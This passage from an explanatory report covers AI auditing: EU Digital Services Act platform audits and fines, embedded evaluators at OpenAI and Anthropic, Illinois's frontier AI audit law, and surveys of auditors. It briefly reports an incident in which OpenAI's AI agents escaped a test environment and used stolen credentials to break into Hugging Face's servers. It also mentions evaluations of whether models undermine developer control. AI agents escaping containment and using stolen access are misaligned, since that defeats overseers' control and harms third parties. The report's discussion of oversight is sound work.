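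More specific guidance has begun to help. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their practices with them, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). In the third round, which platforms were still publishing in early December 2026, Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site. It argued that users would move to less safe sites and that checks threatened adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected these arguments and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

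### Audits that stop short of the algorithms

Under the regulation, auditors judge whether a platform identified its risks appropriately and whether its safeguards are effective. The suggested methods for testing algorithms include simulated environments, automated collection of data from the live service, and adversarial testing. The regulation also mentions chat functions based on large language models.

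In the first round, auditors mostly checked procedures. At YouTube, EY inspected the recommender system's code and documentation and confirmed that the main parameters matched the public description. It also examined the scoring in YouTube's risk assessment, but Holznagel found no clear sign that EY had judged the risks itself. In a section on limitations, EY warned that algorithms may be biased or may not work as intended, and stated that it gave no assurance on their "design, operation, and monitoring". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn.

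Such a warning is fair if it means that nobody can guarantee every output of a recommender system, but the possibility of bias is a reason to test for it. Auditors could, for instance, create accounts for fictional 14-year-olds and record how soon they see videos about self-harm. Checking that the listed parameters are correct wouldn't show how soon those videos appear.

Auditors tested other functions only lightly. EY said it inspected "a submission" and the confirmation that followed to check that Facebook confirms receipt of complaints about illegal content. Germany's earlier law on social networks led to broader tests, in which testers sent many complaints and observed how platforms responded. Zornetta also found that few auditors compared a platform's transparency reports with the EU's public database of moderation decisions, which might have revealed contradictions.

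### From audit findings to fines

By December 2026 the Commission had imposed DSA fines of €870 million, as Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, reports. AliExpress accounts for €550 million and X for €120 million, which leaves €200 million for the Chinese marketplace Temu. No published evidence traces any of these fines to an audit finding:

- The Commission's case against X began before the first audit. The fine of December 2025 concerned transparency and rests on the Commission's own findings. FTI's criticism concerned systemic risk, on which the Commission had not yet decided.
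- At AliExpress, KPMG had withheld 19 conclusions in the first round because the Commission was already investigating.
- Temu's audit report was missing when most other platforms published theirs in late 2025.

FTI, the most critical auditor of the first round, had also passed X on giving researchers access to public data, although the Commission had accused X in its preliminary charges of failing to do so.

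In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the DSA, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has joined Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the €120 million fine. The European Commission (2026) announced in November that it had preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the DSA as well.

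Audits may still influence enforcement in ways outsiders can't see. For example, an official could have used an audit report to decide which documents to request. The Commission describes audits as one of several sources for its supervision. Scott (2025) reports in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that the Commission and national regulators spent a year searching the first assessments and audits for recurring risks.

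In late 2025 and early 2026, users had X's chatbot Grok alter photos of real people to undress them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the results included at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. Vergnolle argues that the DSA's rules on systemic risk should have helped prevent this. Platforms must assess a new function before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on such risks, and auditors must check that they did. BDO's audit covered the period up to 30 June 2025, months before these images appeared. It is impossible to know whether X would have caught the danger by following FTI's earlier advice. The Commission is investigating.

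On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week consultation on how well the DSA works, including the role of outside groups in enforcing it. Critics of the audits can use the consultation to ask for clearer criteria and an end to the gaps in the audits during investigations.

### Researchers as a second check

The DSA also gives researchers a legal right to platform data, so that people the platform neither chose nor paid can study its effects. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Under Article 40(12), eligible researchers apply directly to a platform for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. Under the other route, a national regulator vets the researchers and their project, and can then require the platform to provide non-public data.

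Suppose an auditor confirms that a video platform has a procedure for reducing the spread of self-harm content. A vetted researcher could request data on what the platform recommended to teenagers before and after it introduced the procedure, and measure whether their exposure to self-harm content fell. If it hadn't, the next auditor would have a reason to doubt the platform's account. The Commission's audit regulation explicitly lets auditors use published work by vetted researchers.

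Researchers can't replace the auditors, because they can get access to platform data only to study systemic risks in the EU and the measures taken against those risks. They have no duty to examine every platform each year, and a platform can obstruct them by refusing or delaying access. Auditors are supposed to check that platforms respect researchers' right to public data, but in the first round EY and KPMG gave no conclusion on this for Facebook and TikTok because the Commission was investigating.

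## Audits of companies that build the most advanced models

DSA audits examine services that the public already uses. Companies that build the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, also run powerful systems internally before release, and those systems can cause harm too. In the United States, outside assessment of these companies is voluntary until 2028, when an Illinois law begins requiring yearly audits. For now, a few specialist groups do these assessments under contracts they negotiate with each company.

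### From testing models to working inside the company

Until recently, most of these groups tested a model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's arrangement with them. OpenAI gave the groups early versions of its models, some with fewer safeguards. Several groups could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI offered to pay every group, though some declined, and payment did not depend on the results. But OpenAI reviewed and approved what the groups published, and their findings were confidential under its contracts.

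Pressure for more access grew after OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, which published a detailed report in late August (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

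Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving such access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a November report by outsiders on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development prompted calls for new regulation.

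On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work inside the company.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | Saved versions and records of the model from one large training run |
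| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, at least one of them for internal use only |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Researchers who work at OpenAI with Goodfire's own software |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of such a contract. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. If it found a serious fault in one, it could not tell the public, but it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's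 board, which receives the complete report.

Apollo Research will publish two reports under similar rules. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but it cannot request the removal of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's right to explain publicly what limited its work as an essential part of the agreement. This is an improvement on the 2025 contracts, which treated even their own terms as confidential.

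Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since the main readers of its work are OpenAI's researchers. He cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

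### The dispute over contacts with METR

In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR.

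The three researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the email for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove that access. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they wrote that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

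The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, because OpenAI has not published what it found. OpenAI kept working with METR, one of the four groups in the November programme, but the programme restricts conversations with staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who has read about them may hesitate to tell an assessor about a problem.

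### What evaluators ask for, and what companies have promised

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, set out their terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask for:

- evaluators who are independent of the company, control their own reports and accept no payment that depends on the findings;
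- several organisations with different expertise, which may disagree openly with each other and with the company;
- public reports on methods, findings and access, with redactions limited in time and purpose, and a direct line to the board;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

OpenAI's programme meets some of these conditions. It uses several groups, and Transluce can take its concerns directly to the board's committee. It clearly fails the last condition. The fourth condition is itself incomplete, because it protects the evaluators but not the employees who talk to them.

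Some signatories run evaluation groups, so they would benefit from more of this work. Critics also question evaluators' independence for non-financial reasons. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Rules about equity and fees don't address that complaint, but a company could partly answer it by hiring evaluators with different outlooks.

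In early December, the White House published deadlines agreed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because an auditor could start work a month before the company has written the standards to audit against.

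### A proposal with four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose something more systematic, which they call frontier AI auditing. They define it as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep and secure access to non-public information. So the auditor has to establish both whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices are good enough. The audit would cover four kinds of risk:

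- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour by the AI system;
- theft of models or user data;
- social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because the danger depends on its software, its hardware and the way it makes decisions. Even if a model refuses to help with a cyberattack in every test, the company might store the model's parameters where thieves can copy them, or give its own staff a version that doesn't refuse. Its managers might also routinely overrule the safety team. An auditor who tested only the released model would miss these problems. The Hugging Face break-in is a real example, since it began in OpenAI's own test environment.

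The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole company | How well the company manages its risks, as well as how a system behaves | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
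| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust, across all relevant systems, processes and risks | The same, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies enough to rule out serious deception | That the company has not misled the auditor on anything important | Not yet feasible |

The top level is hard to reach because the auditor would have to look for activity the company has not disclosed, such as a second training run on other computers. OpenAI's November programme gives assessors more access than earlier testing did, but each of the four groups has a narrow subject. AAL-2 requires a conclusion about the whole company, which the groups could not reach even together, because none is examining matters such as how well OpenAI protects its models from theft.

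The proposal also recommends a programme to accredit auditors and a non-profit body to oversee them through audits of their work, with government-approved standards. It recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard contracts that prevent companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. It calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain from greater demand for audits. The 2025 experiment with a hidden objective offers some support for deep access, but it can't show how much more an auditor would learn from examining a whole company.

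### The Illinois law

Illinois became the first US state to require such audits when its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The Act covers large frontier developers, defined as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company with lower revenue that trains such a model must publish some information about it but doesn't need an audit.

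Each large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
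- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Bias in hiring or benefits is therefore outside the audit.

Under the law's text, the framework and audit duties both begin on 1 January 2028, though summaries of the law differ on the framework date. A company that qualifies as a large developer after that date gets 90 days before the audit duty applies. The law itself takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and from that day large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model, and the report must include the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. These reports appear to be due from 2027,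 because the text gives no later start date for them.

The yearly audit works as follows:

1. The developer hires an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The developer gives the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and it may restrict copying and note-taking.
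3. The auditor writes a report, which the lead auditor signs.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.
5. The developer keeps the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend any improvements. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior people have the responsibility and the power to carry out the framework. It must also name the audit staff, disclose conflicts of interest, and describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed.

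These requirements would produce much more informative reports than New York City's hiring audits, but the law has several gaps. It sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may appear long after January 2028. The developer redacts the reports itself to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions where it can, but even the Attorney General is entitled only to a redacted version. The law refers to access to "materials" and doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the model, though an auditor could argue that both are necessary. It also lets the developer choose its auditor, as Gujarat's polluting plants did, and no public body has to approve the choice.

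Two further gaps matter in light of the OpenAI dispute. The law protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report to the outside auditor. The audit also covers only the section of the law on frameworks and transparency. A different section requires the company to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported them all.

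If a developer skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. Nobody else can sue under the law. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The maximum fine under the DSA is a much larger share of revenue. A developer may therefore worry more about having a bad audit report on its own website than about the penalty.

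A developer can instead comply with a federal law that the state has recognised as equivalent, but only if that law also requires independent audits. Congress has not passed such a law.

### California, New York and the EU code of practice

Illinois took most of its law from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model for the three states, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework but not to commission an audit, although California's expert working group had recommended third-party audits.

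Accounts of New York's AI safety law conflict because the law changed. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a yearly compliance audit in the original act, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* mentions the audit requirement only when describing the bill as introduced. Both report that the final law has no such requirement. The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* confirms this, as it replaces the original article with one that doesn't require an audit. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

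Large developers in New York will still have to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A developer could comply by reporting that none were. A state office can make rules and consider further reporting requirements, but the wording of that power concerns disclosure, so it would be a weak basis for restoring the audit requirement.

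The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further than either state on testing models. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to their own tests, unless it is at least as safe as a model that has already been through the process or the company searched early for a suitable evaluator and found none. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories also commit to giving independent evaluators free access to the model after its release for research on its risks.

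These commitments cover tests of a model, while the Illinois audit covers whether a company followed its procedures. A developer could satisfy the code with a good outside test of a model even if its managers ignore the results, and it could pass the Illinois audit without any outside test of the model.

### Auditing a company against its own rules

The main objection to the Illinois audit is that the audited company writes most of the criteria. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that gives "meaningful help" to someone building a biological weapon, and another promises not to release one that gives "decisive help". The second developer could release a more dangerous model than the first and still get a clean report. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased models, but sets no minimum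 for any of them.

The law may encourage vagueness, since the state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague. Illinois asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. New York, which does not require an audit, asks for a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. A developer in Illinois can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The first DSA audits had a similar problem when EY judged Facebook partly by Meta's own definitions.

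Supporters can reply that an audit against a company's own rules still catches broken promises. A company might promise in its framework that senior managers will review every risk assessment before a release, and the auditor might find that they signed two a week after release. Outsiders would otherwise be unlikely to learn of this. Because the framework is public, they can also criticise a weak promise before anyone audits it. This is a good argument for the audit, but it concerns the company's honesty and discipline more than the safety of its models.

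Models change quickly, and a threshold written into law in 2026 could be useless by 2028. Some argue that nobody yet knows enough to set the right limits in law anyway. These are reasons to keep numbers out of statutes, but a regulator could still set minimum requirements and revise them every year instead of letting each company choose its own.

Brundage and colleagues avoid much of the problem by having auditors also apply regulations and industry best practice and letting them define their own measures. SB 315 takes a small step in this direction by requiring each framework to explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards. An auditor who thought a threshold recklessly high could probably mention it in the recommendations but would have trouble calling it a violation.

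The assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic depend less on the companies' frameworks. METR, for example, sets its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI gave it access to. But OpenAI chose the run and can end the arrangement, whereas an Illinois developer can't lawfully refuse its yearly audit. Legislators could combine the two approaches by requiring the auditor to report how much danger a framework would permit, as well as whether the company followed it.

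## Staff, money and tools: what surveys of auditors show

When Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028, developers will have to find auditors with access to experts in frontier model safety, and few groups have such experts. Other kinds of AI audit also depend on a small and loosely defined workforce. Much of what is known about these auditors is self-reported, in surveys and interviews.

### What auditors do and what they want from the law

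For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI audits or related work. They interviewed ten leaders in the field and received 152 responses to an anonymous survey about methods, obstacles and preferred laws. Only 56 respondents had ever taken part in an audit, and most respondents were in the US.

Auditors and non-auditors largely agreed on what the law should require:

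- 95% wanted compulsory audits, though 53% would limit them to high-stakes systems.
- 82% wanted compulsory disclosure of results. About half of these wanted only the key metrics published, and the rest wanted the full code, methods and results.
- 86% held both the vendor and its client responsible for bias in a purchased tool.
- Accreditation of auditors was unpopular. Asked to rank 13 possible measures, 75 people put it last.

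A law requiring audits would benefit people who sell them, but most respondents had never done an audit. Some people worry that accreditation could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups.

In practice, auditors fell short of these ideals. Of 43 auditors asked for a link to their work, four linked to any results, and several said confidentiality agreements prevented disclosure. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an audit firm, said clients would not hire her if she demanded disclosure. About 41% of auditors called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two provided documents showing they had done so.

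The auditors ranked cost and companies' unwillingness to be audited as their two biggest obstacles. Several interviewees said company lawyers would rather not know about a problem they might then have to fix. Even after a company agreed to an audit, auditors had little power. Of the 43 who answered, 28 had no commitment from the company to fix problems by a set date, and 80% had recommended changes that were never made.

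None of the 11 internal auditors lacked necessary data or technical access, but 58% of the 12 hired outside auditors did, as did half of the 16 auditors with no contract, such as journalists. These groups were very small. The survey also predates enforcement of New York City's hiring law and the first DSA audits, so its finding that 75% considered regulation "not or barely present" is out of date.

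### Many tools for testing, few for anything else

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, mostly in North America, and catalogued 390 auditing tools, from software to checklists.

| Stage of the audit | Typical tools | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Finding harms and systems to audit | Incident databases, bug bounties | 43 |
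| Choosing standards | Statements of principles, checklists | 184 |
| Getting data through the company | Interfaces that the company controls | 12 |
| Collecting data independently | Web scrapers, data donated by users | 42 |
| Analysing performance | Tests of accuracy and fairness | 116 |
| Communicating results | Data visualisation | 2 |
| Pressing for change | Legal databases, tools for organising | 13 |

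The numbers add up to more than 390, probably because some tools serve more than one stage. The catalogue ends in September 2023, so its count is out of date, but the interviews help explain why auditors can still lack the help they need when many tools exist.

Standards were the largest category, but 75 of the 184 entries were statements of principles or similar documents. One auditor at a civil society group asked what auditors should be auditing for. Others wanted guidance on privacy and explainability as well as fairness. Only two tools were designed for qualitative analysis, which an auditor would need to interpret interviews with claimants or caseworkers.

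Auditors do much of their work before testing a system. A government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what a dataset's tables and columns meant and how to combine them. Ojewale and colleagues found no tool designed to help auditors with this. Journalists wrote their own programs to collect data from websites, and these broke whenever a site changed unexpectedly.

Collecting data without permission also carries legal risk. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated. Auditors in the US worried that they could be prosecuted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, for breaking a website's terms of service. In 2025 *Can AI be Auditable?* still listed weak legal protection for independent auditors among the field's problems.

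Some of the journalists preferred to work without inside access anyway. One called such access a potential "trap" because the company controls what a visitor sees, while the system's outputs show what happens to people. But the Rotterdam journalists relied on having the model itself.

### Newer surveys, and what no survey can measure

More recent studies have been smaller or narrower. For *Audit Cards*, researchers interviewed ten experts on AI evaluations in 2025. Several said that people judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and past work. They also said that the time an audit needs conflicts with companies' wish to release models quickly.

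The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) drew on interviews with 15 experts. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the institute asked practitioners how customers and investors could encourage companies to buy assurance as governments lost interest in new AI rules.

The largest of the recent surveys concerns robustness, meaning how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) asked practitioners whether they supported a set of proposed requirements for robustness audits. Researchers invited 1,720 people they had found on GitHub and LinkedIn, and 143 responded. Some respondents may never have done an audit, because experience in a related field such as model evaluation or AI safety was enough to take part. Only 8% of those invited responded, so they may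 have been unusually interested in the subject.

All of these studies record what people do, or say they do, and what they think. An auditor can use a good method badly, and one who complains about access may still have found the main fault. To judge an audit's quality, someone has to read the report or repeat the work. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examined five published audits of software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. The standard for these audits used vague language and left key concepts undefined, so auditors could comply with it without achieving its aims. A survey of the auditors would probably not have revealed this.

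Brundage and colleagues suggest the second approach, in which a separate auditor with the same access repeats an audit. If two auditors regularly reach different conclusions from the same evidence, the method is unreliable. In May 2026, an Ada Lovelace Institute report still found limited evidence on whether current assurance approaches work, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

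### Papers about audits that name no auditor

The research literature also has gaps. Davis and colleagues published a review in August 2026 of "system integration audits", which examine how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with other systems and with the people around them. They started with 4,259 documents, removed 1,468 duplicate or retracted ones, and kept the 58 that met their criteria.

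Only 26 of the 58 documents used the word "auditor", usually without stating the person's position or qualifications. Thirty-eight proposed or outlined an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents covered 33 qualities an audit might assess, from accuracy to trust.

Davis and colleagues compared these audits with aviation audits, which have three features: an independent outside auditor, a systematic process that follows a standard, and tests of the whole system where the risk concerns the whole system. The 58 documents met the third criterion, because the reviewers had selected them for it, but mostly did not meet the first two. Nearly three-quarters used an internal approach, and responsibility was often spread among developers, users and other people, so the auditee was in effect auditing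 itself. Davis and colleagues therefore conclude that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

That conclusion follows partly from how they chose the documents. They accepted any document that discussed an audit, however it used the word, so some were bound to fail a stricter definition. They also searched mainly academic databases, in November 2024. Researchers get published for proposing new methods, while a firm that audits a bank's software has little reason to write a paper about it. The review is good evidence that researchers use the word loosely, but weaker evidence of what paid auditors do.

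### How many auditors there are

The UK has unusually detailed figures on the AI assurance market. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports that a government study counted 524 firms selling AI assurance goods and services in 2024, including 84 specialists. The 524 firms together employed over 12,500 people and added about £1.01 billion to the economy.

The total of 12,500 includes people at firms that sell software or advice, not just auditors, and third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Forecasts are even less certain. The government has projected a UK market of more than £6.5 billion by 2035 in one estimate and £18.8 billion in another, which assumes that barriers to AI adoption disappear.

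By contrast, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing the state's bill to register AI auditors. In the letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the groups cited a lack of standards and rules of conduct, and too few resources for complex audits. The UK government wants to promote an industry and the business groups wanted to stop a bill, so both had an interest in how they described the supply. But both descriptions could be accurate, since a country can have hundreds of assurance firms and very few that can carry out an independent audit to a common standard.

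A market total also doesn't show how many accredited certifiers or notified bodies could take a hospital's case, or how many staff a regulator has to check their work. Public bodies have shortages too. Imperial College London describes a lack of in-house knowledge, staff and infrastructure as one of the most critical barriers to adopting AI across UK defence and security.

Auditors are also concentrated in rich countries. The founding leaders of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors are all in the US, the UK, the EU and Canada, according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*. Costanza-Chock and colleagues received one survey response each from auditors in Africa, Asia and South America, though they had advertised the survey only in English.

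### What an audit costs and how long it takes

Audit prices are hard to estimate. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave NTIA an estimate of hundreds of thousands of dollars per audit. Calculating a few impact ratios from hiring data should cost far less than examining a frontier developer, so a single average would mean little.

Audits vary just as widely in length. Transluce planned six weeks for its work at OpenAI. Apollo Research planned four months with six people on a single subject, which would be two years of work for one person if all six worked full time. GAO's audit of the IRS took about two years. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international cybersecurity scheme, takes six months to a year on average, according to a 2021 survey that the UK government cites, and many firms decided against it because of the cost.

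### The skills an audit team needs

Few people have every skill that an AI audit requires, so auditors usually need a team. The invented benefits case shows what each skill is for:

| Skill | What the team would use it for |
|---|---|
| Statistics | Estimating missed fraud from a sample of 1,000 claims |
| Machine learning | Tracing the gap between groups to the training data |
| Security | Checking whether someone could alter scores or logs |
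| Law | Establishing what the agency may do before it proves fraud |
| Knowledge of the sector | Telling fraud from an honest mistake on a form |
| Contact with affected people | Learning what a stopped payment does to a household |

The right combination of skills seems to be the hardest thing to find. UK assurance providers told the government that they struggled to recruit people with the full range of skills. An auditor interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues described a gap in culture or communication between lawyers and engineers. Davis and colleagues cite a radiology audit in which a radiologist and a data scientist had to sit together for hours and read every case where the AI had failed, because neither could have done the job alone.

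The work auditors do suggests which skills are scarcest. In the 2022 survey, more than 70% of auditors measured accuracy for separate groups or checked data for bias, which requires knowledge of statistics and machine learning. Fewer than 40% tested whether systems could resist deliberate attacks. Contact with affected people was probably rarest, since only two auditors could document it. These figures may reflect what clients were willing to pay for as well as what auditors could do.

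Training is patchy. A practitioner quoted in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from* said "there's no university course for this" and described learning from standards, professional contacts and software demonstrations.

AI can take over part of the work. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* reports that some assurance teams already use AI agents to test every record instead of a sample. An agent could read all 190,000 claims the benefits tool let through, though investigators would still have to establish which were fraudulent. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) examined how AI help changes auditors' work, then asked four e-commerce practitioners what else they would need to know before acting on the findings. Practitioners in other industries might need different information.

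### The UK's plan for a profession

The UK government's roadmap, published in September 2025, is an attempt to make the quality of auditors easier to judge. The government considered three ways to do this:

- certify or register individual practitioners who have the right skills;
- certify the processes they use, such as a bias test;
- accredit whole firms.

The government chose to start with individuals rather than processes or firms. Technical standards for AI are still developing, so certifying a process could suggest agreement that doesn't exist and make the process harder to update. Firms offer such varied services that common accreditation requirements would be hard to write. The government thought it was too early to create a regulated profession for individuals. It planned to introduce a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework first, and certification later, possibly starting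 with auditors.

The roadmap also included commitments to identify what information auditors need from the companies they examine and to set up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, due to open for applications in spring 2026.

Progress has been slow. The consortium responsible for the code, the framework and the map did not launch until June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs it, and the trade association techUK leads its industry group, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). By late September, all three documents were still in preparation, and the field had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to enforce standards. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that a new Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, has launched to support the fund's aims, but still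 describes the fund as about to open.

A voluntary certificate would avoid the main objection to accreditation, because journalists and campaigners could go on testing systems without one. Buyers would learn more from it than from an entry in California's register, which requires no minimum qualification. But it would not certify the audit itself, and even a skilled auditor cannot examine training data that the client withholds. The map of information needs may therefore matter as much as the certificate, if companies have to follow it. So far the government has promised only to "explore levers" for putting the resulting guidelines into practice.

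## How audit findings reach regulators
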